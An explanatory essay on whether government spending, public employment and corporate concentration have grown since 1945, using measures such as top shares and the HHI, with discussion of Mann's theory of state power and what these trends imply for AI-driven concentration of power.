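# Whether governments and large companies have grown since 1945, and what that implies for AI and the concentration of power

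## What counts as size, power and concentration

Since the Second World War, economists, historians and sociologists have tried to work out whether governments and large companies have grown. They have mostly worked separately, studying public spending, the strength of states, or the largest firms' share of business. Their answers differ, partly because they measure different things.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that AI could let a handful of people do what has so far taken a huge workforce. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. If large organisations have been growing for eighty years, AI may extend an existing trend. If they have not, a forecast of concentration needs other support, such as an explanation of how AI would remove whatever has limited their growth.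 The profile also points out that power is still fairly spread out, since more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of a year's output).

### Four quantities

"Gaining ground" can mean at least four things. An organisation's size is the resources it commands, such as money, staff or assets. Its reach is how much of people's lives it affects. Its capacity is what it can get done, which for a government includes collecting a tax or running a school in every district. Concentration of control is how few people direct the organisation and how far they can act without anyone else's consent.

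A government can grow without its ministers gaining discretion. Suppose the law sets each state pension by a formula and the population ages. Spending rises every year, and so does the government's size on any budget measure, but ministers cannot decide anything that they could not decide the year before. The pension does give the state leverage over the people who live on it, but ministers can use that leverage only once the formula no longer binds them.

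A state's reach can also grow while its relative size shrinks. Schroeder's *Introduction* to a book of essays on the sociologist Michael Mann summarises Mann's history of power, in which the European state took on more functions during the nineteenth century but shrank relative to the rest of society. For companies, the trend depends on whether size is measured by sales or by jobs. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, in *Business Concentration around the World*, found that the top 1 percent of firms in six countries took about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 percent by the 2010s, while the largest 1 percent of employers kept roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century.

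Control is the hardest of the four to measure from a balance sheet. Two retailers with the same sales, staff and assets would count as equally large, even if the founder holds most of the votes at one and scattered shareholders can replace the board at the other.

Yet control is closest to what people fear. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the group uses it to disempower most people severely, and the result is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Much ordinary concentration doesn't meet these conditions. If a few people can decide matters that affect many without needing their consent,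 power is already concentrated, even if the next election ends the situation.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann 1984) offers the most useful distinction for keeping these things apart, between despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's elite can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power without much infrastructural power with the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can have anyone at hand beheaded but is little threat to subjects out of her sight. A modern tax office is the opposite case. It can assess and tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, but it cannot order an execution. Classifying states as high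 or low on each kind of power gives four types.

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Mann argues that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with a great push from industrialisation, while despotic power has only gone up and down. There were non-despotic states in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC. Strength in one kind of power does not guarantee strength in the other. Mann judges that Britain, whose despotic power was weak, mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than either Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did. When Westerners in the 1980s complained about the growing power of the state, Mann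 thought they could only sensibly mean infrastructural power, since despotic power was if anything still declining.

Part of Mann's explanation is that the techniques behind infrastructural power are not exclusive to states. Writing began in Mesopotamia among temple and palace scribes, and for a long time it served the rulers. Then simpler alphabets spread among traders and village priests, and the advantage passed to decentralised peoples such as the Phoenicians and the Greeks. States also borrowed from others, and Soviet accounting and surveillance resembled methods that capitalist firms had pioneered. On this account, a new technique can strengthen rulers at first and their rivals later, or the reverse, and it is hard to predict from its origin who will end up with it.

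The table separates the two kinds of power, but Mann concedes that they are linked in practice, because a state that can enforce more rules is more likely to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups, even in a democracy. A later article, *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, goes further and argues that states can use infrastructural power for despotic ends, especially in wartime, though the same channels also let firms and civil society groups contest what the state is doing. This seems right, and it makes the right-hand column of the table more worrying, because a bureaucratic state could become an authoritarian one without building any new machinery if the people who run it escaped the groups that now control them.

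Infrastructural power is roughly reach plus capacity. Despotic power is close to concentration of control but not the same, since a ruling party can ignore everyone outside it even when control within the party is spread among thousands of officials who bargain with one another. These terms fit states better than companies. As Mann puts it, General Motors rules the assembly of cars and some of the life chances of its workers, shareholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit.

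Mann has a second scheme that can be used to compare states with companies. *The sources of social power* distinguishes four sources. Ideological power comes from organising knowledge and meaning, as churches do. Economic power comes from organising production and exchange, military power from organising violence, and political power from running a state, with its central rule over a bounded territory. A rich company may have a great deal of economic power and no soldiers. Schroeder calls the separation of military from political power contentious, since modern states usually control both. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), an article on AI governance, uses five headings instead: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. The exact number matters less here than the fact that budgets and sales figures, which go back furthest, mainly track economic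 resources.

### Top shares and the HHI

Two formulas do most of the work in the research on companies. The top share is the part of a total that the largest firms hold. If firms are ranked by sales, with s₁ the sales of the largest, and S is the sales of all firms together, then

top share of the n largest firms = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / S

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, uses every firm. With m₁, m₂ and so on as each firm's market share in percent, and N firms in the market,

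HHI = m₁² + m₂² + … + m_N²

Take an economy of ten firms that all sell the same product, with sales of 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2. Sales total 100, so each firm's sales equal its percentage share. The top 10 percent of firms (one firm) has 40 percent of sales, and the top 20 percent (two firms) has 60 percent. The HHI is 1,600 + 400 + 100 + 64 + 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 2,258. It would be 1,000 with ten equal firms and 10,000 with a monopoly.

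Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, and the HHI rises when any two firms merge. If the firms with sales of 20 and 10 merge, the largest firm still has 40 percent of sales, but the HHI rises by 400, to 2,658.

This sensitivity requires detailed data. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) studies American corporations from 1918 to 2018 but could not compute an HHI, because that requires the size of every firm, and the tax authority publishes only the number of firms in each size band and their combined figures. These bands are enough to estimate a top share. If the top 1 percent is 1,000 firms, and the highest bands contain 900 firms while the next contains 400, a researcher can count the highest bands in full and add a quarter of the next band's total. The paper's main method instead fits a curve through the bands, and the results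 are almost identical.

Aggregate concentration is the top share measured over a whole economy, whatever the firms sell, while market concentration is how far a few sellers dominate the market for one product or place. A chain that opens shops in a hundred towns raises aggregate concentration but may leave each town with more competition than before. Ma and colleagues give the example of a small rental company that has almost a monopoly in the Chicago neighbourhood of Hyde Park.

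### The choice of denominator

If ten tiny firms, each with sales of 0.1, join the ten-firm economy, total sales rise by only 1 percent. But the top 10 percent of firms is now two firms instead of one, so its share of sales rises from 40 percent to 59 percent. The largest firm's share falls from 40 percent to 39.6 percent, and the HHI falls from 2,258 to about 2,214. Researchers using the same data could therefore report a sharp rise in concentration or a slight fall, depending on the measure they chose.

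The problem is a live one, because the number of American corporations grew from 629,000 in 1950 to 5.8 million in 2010. The "top 1 percent" meant about 6,300 firms at the start of that period and about 58,000 at the end. Kwon and colleagues deal with this by also measuring the top 1 percent as a share of the top 10 percent. Suppose the sizes of large firms follow a Pareto distribution, a common pattern in which a few members are enormous. The combined size of the n largest firms is then proportional to n^(1−1/k), where k describes how quickly sizes fall away. With N firms in all, dividing the top 1 percent by the top 10 percent gives

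(0.01N / 0.1N)^(1−1/k) = 0.1^(1−1/k)

and N has dropped out. Small newcomers no longer affect the result. In the American data this measure moves almost exactly with the ordinary top 1 percent share, so the growing count of firms does not explain the rise that Kwon and colleagues report.

Another remedy is to follow a fixed number of firms, but the same number is a larger share of all firms in Denmark than in the United States. Ma and colleagues therefore also try 100 firms per million people, or 600 firms in a country of 6 million. The result can also depend on how many of the largest firms a researcher counts. White (2002), in *Trends in Aggregate Concentration in the United States*, found that the largest companies' share of the American economy fell in the 1980s and early 1990s, while the share held by Kwon and colleagues' top 1 percent was rising. Yet in White's own data the average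 firm was getting bigger, and the Gini coefficients for employment and payroll, which measure inequality between firms, rose from 1988 to 1999.

Whether a government has grown also depends on whether its spending is compared with GDP or population. Suppose a government spends 30 out of a national output of 100, and a generation later it spends 50 out of 200, with prices and population unchanged. Its spending has fallen from 30 percent of GDP to 25 percent, but has risen by two thirds per person. The share of GDP is more useful for assessing the tax burden, while spending per person is a better guide to how many police officers or computers the state can field against a given number of citizens.

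### Why 1945 is an awkward starting point

In 1945 the main combatants had armies and war budgets at or near their peak, and most of them demobilised within a few years, so any series that starts in that year starts from a high point. Take a hypothetical government that spent 20 percent of GDP in 1938, 50 percent in 1945, 25 percent in 1950 and 40 percent today. Its spending as a share of GDP has fallen by a fifth since 1945, but it has risen by three fifths since 1950 and doubled since 1938.

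Measuring from the end of an earlier war creates the same problem. Schroeder reports that, by Mann's reckoning, Western states were largest relative to society at the end of the Napoleonic Wars. A historian who started in 1815 would therefore find that government shrank for a century, even though states acquired many of their modern functions in that period.

Moving the start to 1938 or 1950 helps, but the choice affects what counts as growth. Starting in 1938 includes whatever the war left behind, such as higher taxes or a larger standing army, whereas starting in 1950 makes those things part of the baseline. Neither year was normal, since several powers were rearming in 1938 and the Korean War began in June 1950.

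The choice matters much less for companies, at least in the United States. Kwon and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of corporations held on average 72 percent of corporate assets in the 1930s and 74 percent in the 1950s. The records for the late 1930s are flawed, however, because most American corporations could not file a single tax return for a parent and its subsidiaries from 1934 to 1941. One business group could therefore be counted as several smaller companies.

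## Government spending since 1945

Governments in rich countries spend a much larger share of national income than they did before the Second World War. Most of the increase came between 1960 and 1980, and nearly all of it went on pensions, health care and other social programmes. Since about 1980 the average share has changed little except during crises, though it has risen in some countries and fallen in others.

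### The record

The longest series is the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Public Finances in Modern History*, which covers 151 countries from 1800 to 2024. Our World in Data republishes it in *Government spending as share of GDP* (2026), where some entries cover only central government and others cover general government, which adds the state and local tiers. A series that switches from one to the other can show growth that didn't happen. Schuyler (2014), in *A Short History of Government Taxing and Spending in the United States*, puts total American government spending at 12.1 percent of GDP in 1930 and 35.6 percent in 2012, so the share roughly tripled. But state and local governments accounted for 9.1 points of the 1930 figure. A series that began with only federal spending and later added the other tiers would start at about 3 percent and show a twelvefold rise.

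*The Size of Government* (Afonso, Schuknecht and Tanzi, 2020) compiles figures for general government spending. Its average includes Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, whose figures cover central government up to 1937 and general government afterwards. The figures for the six countries shown here have no such break.

| Spending, % of GDP | About 1937 | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
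| United States | 19.7 | 27.0 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| United Kingdom | 30.0 | 32.2 | 47.6 | 35.4 | 41.1 |
| France | 29.0 | 34.6 | 46.3 | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Germany | 34.1 | 32.9 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 43.9 |
| Sweden | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| Japan | 25.4 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 39.2 |
| Average of rich countries | 23.4 | 27.9 | 43.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 |

The table has no figures between 1937 and 1960. *The Leviathan Untamed* (Bastianin, Del Bo and Florio, 2026) puts American spending in the 1950s at about 20 percent of GDP, which suggests that the US government was not much larger relative to the economy after the war than in 1937.

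For recent years the best comparison comes from figures that the IMF published in April 2026.

| Spending, % of GDP | 2019 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.8 | 44.7 | 37.7 |
| United Kingdom | 38.3 | 49.3 | 43.6 |
| France | 55.3 | 61.7 | 57.5 |
| Germany | 45.5 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| Sweden | 48.8 | 52.0 | 49.4 |
| Japan | 36.4 | 43.6 | 36.9 |
| Brazil | 43.0 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| South Africa | 31.4 | 34.6 | 34.2 |
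| China | 33.6 | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| India | 27.4 | 31.8 | 28.5 |
| Indonesia | 16.4 | 18.4 | 16.2 |

The two tables are not directly comparable. Afonso and colleagues put US government spending in 2017 at 37.8 percent of GDP, while the IMF puts it at 35.2 percent, so part of any apparent change between the tables comes from a difference in method. The IMF's figures for many poorer countries, including Kenya and Bangladesh, cover only central government, and South Africa's cover local government only in part. Afonso and colleagues put average spending in emerging and developing countries at 31.3 percent of GDP in 2018, not far above what rich countries spent in 1960.

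Growth in the spending share slowed during the 1970s. Gallegati and Tamberi (2022), in *Long swings in the growth of government expenditure*, studied 17 developed countries from 1880 to 2018 and found that the last great wave of growth peaked in the early 1970s. By 1980 the average share had almost stopped rising. Between 1980 and 2000 the share fell by more than 5 points of GDP in the Netherlands (from 55.2 to 41.8 percent), Britain, Sweden, Belgium and Ireland, and rose by more than 5 points in France, Italy, Japan, Spain, Portugal and Finland. By 2017 Britain had reversed nearly half of its decrease, while Sweden's share had continued to fall.

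### What the money goes on

Social spending, which covers pensions, health care, unemployment benefit and family support, rose from an average of 9.1 percent of GDP in 1960 to 24.1 percent in 2016 in the countries that Afonso and colleagues cover. Total spending rose by 16 percentage points of GDP over almost the same period, so social spending accounts for about 15 of those points. All other spending, including schools, roads, armies and interest, rose from about 19 percent of GDP to 20 percent.

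Some of this social spending goes to transfers, which are payments for which the recipient supplies nothing in return, and some pays for services. Pensions, the largest transfer, rose from 4.5 to 9.4 percent of GDP. Public health care, which is mostly a service, rose from 2.4 to 7 percent. In 2018 the average rich country spent 21.4 percent of GDP on transfers, 16.7 percent on running public services, 3.3 percent on investment and 1.1 percent on net interest. Emerging and developing countries spent about as much on running services (16.9 percent) but less than half as much on transfers (9.9 percent), which accounts for the whole gap in government spending between the two groups.

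Bastianin and colleagues report that American defence spending fell from over 7 percent of GDP in 1970 to 3 percent in 2023, while public spending on health rose from under 3 percent to about 10 percent. The European Union's members spent 1.3 percent of GDP on defence in 2023, though that share is now rising.

Interest payments fell by almost 2 points of GDP in the average rich country between 2000 and 2017, partly offsetting a 3-point rise in all other spending. Since then countries have diverged. The gap between the IMF's figures for budget balances with and without interest implies that American net interest rose from 2.3 percent of GDP in 2019 to 3.6 percent in 2025. In Japan, which has the highest public debt relative to GDP of any rich country, it fell from 0.6 percent to 0.2 percent. According to the IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026), public debt worldwide stood at just under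 94 percent of GDP in 2025 and will reach 100 percent by 2029. In Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026), the IMF's fiscal director, Rodrigo Valdés, names defence, ageing and climate investment as further pressures on public finances.

Governments can change little of their spending in any one year. Transfers and interest make up more than half of spending in the average rich country, and both are set by formulas or contracts already in force. Public-sector pay takes another 9.9 percent of GDP, which leaves roughly a quarter of the budget open to quick change. In the United States, Congress votes each year on only the "discretionary" part of the federal budget, which is about a quarter of the total, and roughly half of that is for defence. When Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy took charge of a new Department of Government Efficiency, Musk talked of cutting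 $1 trillion to $2 trillion from federal spending of around $6.9 trillion. The IMF puts American general government spending at 37.7 percent of GDP in both 2024 and 2025.

Over a decade, legislators have more discretion because they can rewrite the spending formulas. Even so, the postwar growth in spending has mostly increased the number of people who depend on the state, and has added much less to the money ministers can direct as they like.

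### Wagner's law

The German economist Adolph Wagner argued in the 1880s that the state's activity expands as a society gets richer. In the usual modern reading, people treat schools, hospitals and social insurance rather as they treat foreign holidays, and spend a growing part of their income on them as it rises. With G for government spending, Y for GDP and N for population, Gallegati and Tamberi estimate

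log(G/Y) = α + β · log(Y/N)

Wagner's law holds if β is above zero. Gallegati and Tamberi's average estimate of β was 0.97 for 1880 to 1939 and 0.77 for 1950 to 2018, but only 0.22 for 1975 to 2018. If a government spends 40 percent of GDP and income per person rises by 10 percent, a β of 0.77 implies that the share rises to about 43 percent, while a β of 0.22 implies just under 41 percent. For the period since 1975, the estimate is negative in six of the 17 countries, including Britain, Germany and Canada. The evidence for a long-run link is also weak. Two series that both trend upwards will look related even if they aren't, and when Gallegati and Tamberi ran a standard test for this over the whole period, only Canada, Germany and the United States passed without an allowance for a break in the relationship.

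Rich countries spend a larger share of GDP on average, which gives the law some support. But Singapore, though much richer than Brazil, spends 15.5 percent of GDP to Brazil's 47.4 percent, so income leaves much of the variation unexplained.

Bastianin and colleagues keep Wagner's law and add a brake. Taxes discourage some work and trade that would have benefited both sides, and in simple models this loss grows with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the damage. If R is the spending share, h the strength of demand for public services and k the strength of resistance to taxes, then

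rate of change of R = hR − kR²

While R is small, the second term has little effect and spending rises as Wagner expected. Growth stops when R reaches h/k. Spending therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which Bastianin and colleagues fitted to data from the G7, the seven large rich democracies. They found a ceiling of about 45 percent of GDP.

The idea is sensible, but the curve fits the data loosely, and they call their estimates preliminary. When they exclude the war years, the estimated ceiling is 84 percent for France, with a standard error of 42 percentage points, and 35.8 percent for the United States. US spending is already above that ceiling on the IMF's current figures. The curve rises fastest in the mid-1950s, but in the data of Afonso and colleagues the G7 average rose by about 1 percentage point between 1937 and 1960 and by 12 points over the next twenty years.

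### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how public services could get more expensive without getting better. Machines let a factory worker make more each year, but a teacher still gives about the same number of lessons. Teachers' pay has to keep up with factory pay or too few people would teach, so lessons become more expensive compared with goods.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 80 make goods and 20 provide public services, and each produces one unit. Factory productivity then doubles, and wages double in both sectors. If the same 20 people stay in public services, the government's share of GDP is still 20 percent, but there are now 160 units of goods for every 20 of services, up from 80. If voters want services to keep pace with goods, about 33 workers have to provide them while the other 67 make about 133 units of goods, and the government's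 share rises to a third. The cost disease therefore raises the government's share only where people want services to keep pace with goods.

Baumol's cost disease should raise spending on labour-heavy services much more than spending on transfers, since paying a pension takes very little labour. Postwar spending fits this pattern poorly. Education is the textbook example of a service that resists automation, but Bastianin and colleagues describe spending on it as stable, at about 5.4 percent of GDP in the United States and 4.7 percent in the European Union. Smaller school-age populations may have masked some of the effect. Health spending did rise sharply, but Afonso and colleagues attribute the growth of social spending mainly to the extension of programmes to everyone and to new medical technology. Baumol's cost disease probably explains part of the rise in health spending and little else.

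### Ageing

The arithmetic of pensions is simple:

pension spending / GDP = (pensioners / workers) × (average pension / output per worker)

If there are 30 pensioners for every 100 workers, and each pension is worth 30 percent of what a worker produces, pensions cost 9 percent of GDP. If the number of pensioners rises to 40, the cost rises to 12 percent without anyone having to vote for it.

On this account, spending should follow the age structure. Afonso and colleagues judge that ageing has become the main driver of social spending, but only in recent years. Ageing can't explain why spending grew fastest between 1960 and 1980, when governments were extending their schemes to new groups and making benefits more generous. Governments can also offset ageing by changing the second term of the formula or by delaying retirement. The IMF projections that Bastianin and colleagues cite show pension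 spending flat or rising only modestly in most G7 countries up to 2068, because of later retirement and lower pensions relative to wages. The same projections show health spending rising by 3 percentage points of GDP in Canada and by almost 9 in Japan, because governments have no comparable way to offset the effect of ageing on health spending.

### Wider voting rights

Incomes are unequal enough that the voter with the median income earns less than the average, and so tends to gain when a tax proportional to income funds equal benefits for everyone. Giving the vote to poorer people lowers the median income among voters, which should increase redistribution.

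Bastianin and colleagues reject the explanation because seven countries ended up on similar paths even though Germany, Italy, Japan and France went through authoritarian rule and Britain, Canada and the United States did not. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because all seven were democracies when spending surged in the 1960s and 1970s.

A better objection is that spending rose over the same years in two countries where women gained the national vote almost 80 years apart. Between 1960 and 1980, public spending rose from 17.2 to 32.8 percent of GDP in Switzerland, where women gained the vote only in 1971, and from 26.9 to 38.1 percent in New Zealand, where they had voted since 1893. A wide franchise may well be necessary for a large welfare state in a democracy, but it doesn't explain why so many countries built one in the same two decades.

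Gallegati and Tamberi think that shifts in ideas explain much of the change in government spending. In the postwar decades economists and politicians worried most about the failures of markets, and from the 1970s they worried more about the failures of governments. This explanation fits the way spending moved together across countries, but Gallegati and Tamberi acknowledge that it is a conjecture they have not tested.

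### The ratchet effect

The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman proposed in 1961 that people get used to a certain level of tax, that a war makes them accept a higher one, and that the government afterwards keeps much of the revenue and finds peacetime uses for it. The American economic historian Robert Higgs put more weight on powers and beliefs. He argued that a crisis leaves behind agencies, legal precedents and a public that expects intervention. Both theories predict that government grows in a crisis and does not fully shrink back afterwards.

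Comparing spending before and after a crisis is not enough to test this, because the share might have risen anyway. Let T be the share that the earlier trend would have produced, P the peak during the crisis and A the share some years later. Then

displacement = A − T

part of the rise retained = (A − T) / (P − T)

For the second figure, 0 means that spending has returned to trend and 1 means that the whole increase remains.

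American federal spending alone passed 40 percent of GDP at the height of the Second World War. Total government spending was 19.7 percent of GDP in 1937 and 27.0 percent in 1960. Even if none of that increase came from a long-term upward trend, at most 36 percent of the wartime rise remained in 1960.

For the average rich country, both the sign and the size of the displacement depend on which trend is used. Actual spending in 1960 was 27.9 percent of GDP. Extending the trend from 1913 to 1937 gives 33.4 percent, so actual spending was 5.5 points below trend. Starting the trend in 1870 instead gives 27.6 percent, almost the same as actual spending. Ending the trend in 1913 gives 15.1 percent, which puts actual spending 12.8 points above trend. However, that gap includes growth that the First World War and the Depression had already caused before the Second World War.

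In Britain, the country that Peacock and Wiseman studied, the ratchet seems to fit the First World War better than the Second. Spending doubled from 12.7 percent of GDP in 1913 to 26.2 percent in 1920, and was 30.0 percent in 1937. By 1960, after a more expensive war, it had risen only another 2.2 points. Over the same period, spending in neutral Sweden rose from 16.5 to 31.0 percent, about twice the American increase. Gallegati and Tamberi similarly conclude that the ratchet fits the evidence from before the Second World War but can't explain the growth in spending after it.

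**The financial crisis of 2008.** Afonso and colleagues report that the crisis raised government spending by 4 to 11 percentage points of GDP, depending on the country. Part of the increase came from the fall in GDP. If a government spends 40 percent of GDP and GDP falls by 5 percent, its spending rises to 42.1 percent of GDP even if it spends no more than before.

Social spending before and after the financial crisis is the best evidence for a ratchet since 1945. It averaged 21.0 percent of GDP in 2007, 23.9 percent in 2009 and 24.1 percent in 2016. The trend since 1999 would have taken it to 21.7 percent by 2016, and the steeper trend since 1980 to 22.5 percent, so spending ended up 1.6 to 2.4 points above trend. The pattern varied by country. Germany and Britain later reversed about half of the increase. In Finland social spending kept climbing, from 26.9 percent in 2009 to 30.8 percent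 in 2016, but the crisis probably did not cause all of that rise, because it had ended years before and the population was also ageing.

**Covid-19.** The average share was nearly flat from 1980 to 2017, so the 2019 level is a reasonable approximation of the trend. By 2025, Japan had kept 7 percent of its 2020 increase over that level, Sweden 19 percent, the United States 21 percent, Britain 48 percent and Germany 89 percent. China was spending less than in 2019, and Brazil was spending more than at the peak.

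Some of the remaining increase has little to do with habits formed in the pandemic. Higher net interest accounts for 1.3 of the 1.9 extra points in the United States, although part of that is interest on debt taken on in 2020 and 2021. Germany's share had fallen to 48.1 percent by 2023 and then rose again. The shares in Australia and Portugal fell below their 2019 levels but were above them by 2025. Under the ratchet theory, spending should stay high after a crisis, but in these three countries it fell first and rose later for other reasons, probably including defence and ageing. Britain comes closest to fitting the theory, since its share has stayed near 44 percent since 2023 and the IMF projects 43.7 percent for 2031.

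Together, the three cases support a weak ratchet. Some of the increase in spending often remains after a crisis, usually well under half, but the amount varies too much between countries for the pattern to count as a law. Spending figures also leave out much of what Higgs had in mind, since an emergency power or a new rule can outlast a crisis and cost almost nothing.

### A constant share of a growing economy

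Government spending per person can keep rising even when spending is a flat share of GDP, as it has been since 1980, because real spending per person is that share multiplied by real GDP per person. If the share stays at 43 percent for 45 years while real GDP per person grows by 2 percent a year, from $30,000 to about $73,000, real spending per person rises from $12,900 to about $31,400.

Economic growth can offset even deep cuts in government spending as a share of GDP. Sweden's share fell from 60.1 percent in 1980 to 49.1 percent in 2017. If GDP per person grows by 2 percent a year, it makes up for a cut of that size in just over ten years, and the government can then spend more on each citizen than it did at the peak. The OECD's *General government expenditures* puts average spending in its 38 member countries, most of them rich, at $22,800 per person in 2023, which was $4,382 more than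 in 2019 before allowing for inflation.

Baumol's point about wages affects what the extra money buys. If public-sector pay rises in line with average incomes, a government whose share of the economy stays constant can employ only as many people per citizen as before. But it can buy 2.44 times as much of anything whose price has risen with inflation, and even more of things that have become cheaper, such as computing.

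## Government employees, state-owned companies and regulation

Spending figures do not show how many people a government employs, which businesses it owns or how many rules it makes. Public employment in rich countries, much like spending, grew until about 1980 and has been fairly stable since. State ownership expanded after the war and shrank from the 1980s. But state-owned companies, many of them Chinese, now make up a growing share of the world's largest firms. Written regulation has kept growing in the United States, though more slowly than the most quoted measure suggests.

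### Public employment

Historical estimates put government employment in rich countries at about 12 percent of all jobs in 1960 and between 17 and 18 percent in 1980. The OECD's *Employment in general government* gives an average of 18.4 percent for 2023. The share is 30.1 percent in Norway and 28.2 percent in Sweden, but below 10 percent in Japan, South Korea and Chile. Employment and spending don't always go together. Japan's government spends about as much relative to GDP as the American government but employs a much smaller share of the workforce.

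American payroll records separate the federal government from the states and localities. They leave out soldiers, farm workers and the self-employed.

| | All government (millions) | Federal (millions) | State and local (millions) | Government share of payroll jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 13% |
| 1975 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 19% |
| 2000 | 21 | 3 | 18 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 23.3 | 2.7 | 20.6 | 15% |

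The total for 2026 comes from the Joint Economic Committee's *Employment Situation* (2026). Nearly all the growth since 1950 was in state and local government, which runs the schools and most of the police. Government's share of jobs peaked in the 1970s and has since fallen most of the way back to its 1950 level.

The number of federal employees has changed little since the late 1960s. According to WBHM's *How does the U.S. federal workforce compare with those in other countries*, the federal government had just over 2 million employees outside the Postal Service in the late 1960s and 2.4 million in January 2025. *Is government too big*, from the think tank Brookings, shows the federal workforce falling from 1.1 percent of the population in 1967 to 0.6 percent in 2018. Federal spending, adjusted for inflation, quintupled over roughly the same half-century.

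The government could spend so much more with the same staff partly because transfers need few people. The Social Security Administration has about 61,000 employees and pays about $1.5 trillion a year to 66 million people, or almost $25 million per employee. Computers have also replaced thousands of the clerks who once kept earnings and military records by hand, and contractors do much of the remaining work.

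### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to shrink the federal workforce. It fell from 3.010 million jobs that month to 2.674 million in August 2026, according to Labor Department figures cited in *Federal Workforce Down 11.2% Since Trump Took Office* (Carney, 2026). Only 11,000 of those jobs were lost after January 2026. Reyes (2026), in *US federal workforce drops to lowest level in 60 years*, warns that temporary census workers complicate comparisons over time, since they pushed the total to 3.4 million in 2010 and nearly 3.2 million in 2020.

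Political Wire's *Nearly 1 in 5 Federal Workers Left Under Trump* (2026) gives a much larger figure, quoting a *Washington Post* report that about one in five government workers has left since the start of Trump's term. The two figures are compatible because agencies replaced some of the people who left. In *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counted nearly 378,000 departures and about 127,000 hires at 22 large agencies during 2025. Their combined staff fell by nearly 256,000, or just over 11 percent.

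The cuts were much deeper in some departments than in others. The Department of Education lost more than 45 percent of its staff, while the Department of Homeland Security, which polices the border and enforces immigration law, lost about 1 percent. A government can therefore shrink without losing much of its ability to coerce people.

The cuts were small relative to both federal spending and total government employment. Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Center Square that they save about $41 billion a year, which is just over 2 percent of the federal deficit and about 0.6 percent of federal spending. The 336,000 lost jobs amount to about 1.4 percent of all American government employment. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) shows little net change in local education jobs between January 2025 and August 2026. *US Economy Lost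 Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports a further drop of 12,000 jobs across all levels of government in November 2026.

### Contractors and grant-funded workers

In *The True Size of Government*, the political scientist Paul Light (1999) estimated that about 17 million people worked for the federal government in 1996, on or off its payroll. That was nearly nine times the official count of 1.9 million full-time civil servants. His total included state and local employees doing work that federal law required of them. Light's later estimates leave them out and cover civil servants, soldiers, postal workers, contractors and people whose jobs depend on federal grants.

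Nobody keeps a list of contract workers, so analysts estimate their number from federal spending. Brookings' *The true size of government is nearing a record high* explains the method. Each federal purchase has an industry code that records what the government bought. Analysts enter the amounts into a model of the American economy, which estimates how many jobs that spending supports at the contractor and its suppliers. For example, if the Navy pays a shipyard $100 million, and each million dollars of shipbuilding supports an estimated three jobs at the yard and two at its suppliers, the contract adds 500 workers to the total. The estimate excludes jobs supported by those workers' own spending, such as jobs at a cafe where they buy lunch.

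On this method the federal workforce numbered about 10 million when Barack Obama took office in 2009. It rose to 11.3 million with the stimulus spending that followed the financial crisis, fell to about 9 million, and then grew by more than 2 million during Trump's first term. The Washington Times (2023) gives a breakdown for the start of Joe Biden's presidency:

| Group | Millions |
|---|---|
| Contractors | 5.0 |
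| Civil servants | 2.2 |
| Grant-funded workers | 1.8 |
| Military | 1.4 |
| Postal workers | 0.5 |

Contractors and grant-funded workers together outnumbered civil servants by about three to one. The Volcker Alliance's *The True Size of Government* shows that this ratio was low and stable from 1984 to 2002, peaked at 3.4 to one in 2010 and had fallen towards its historical average by 2015.

These figures are best read as rough estimates of the employment that federal money supports. According to Brookings, the largest contract of fiscal 2022 was for 10 million doses of Pfizer's Covid-19 drug Paxlovid. Buying the drug supports jobs at Pfizer, but it doesn't let the federal government direct Pfizer's chemists as it could if it employed them.

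The totals also depend on the method used. Light's *Fact Sheet on the New True Size of Government* (2003) put contract and grant jobs at just over 8 million in 2002, about twice the figure that Light's revised method later gave for the same year. Only figures from the same method can show a trend, and neither method shows steady growth. Brookings' *Pressure to Grow* reports totals from the older method, which fell from 14 million in 1990 to 12.2 million about a decade later, as the end of the Cold War cut the number of soldiers and defence contractors. Under the revised method, the total fluctuated between about 9 and 11 million.

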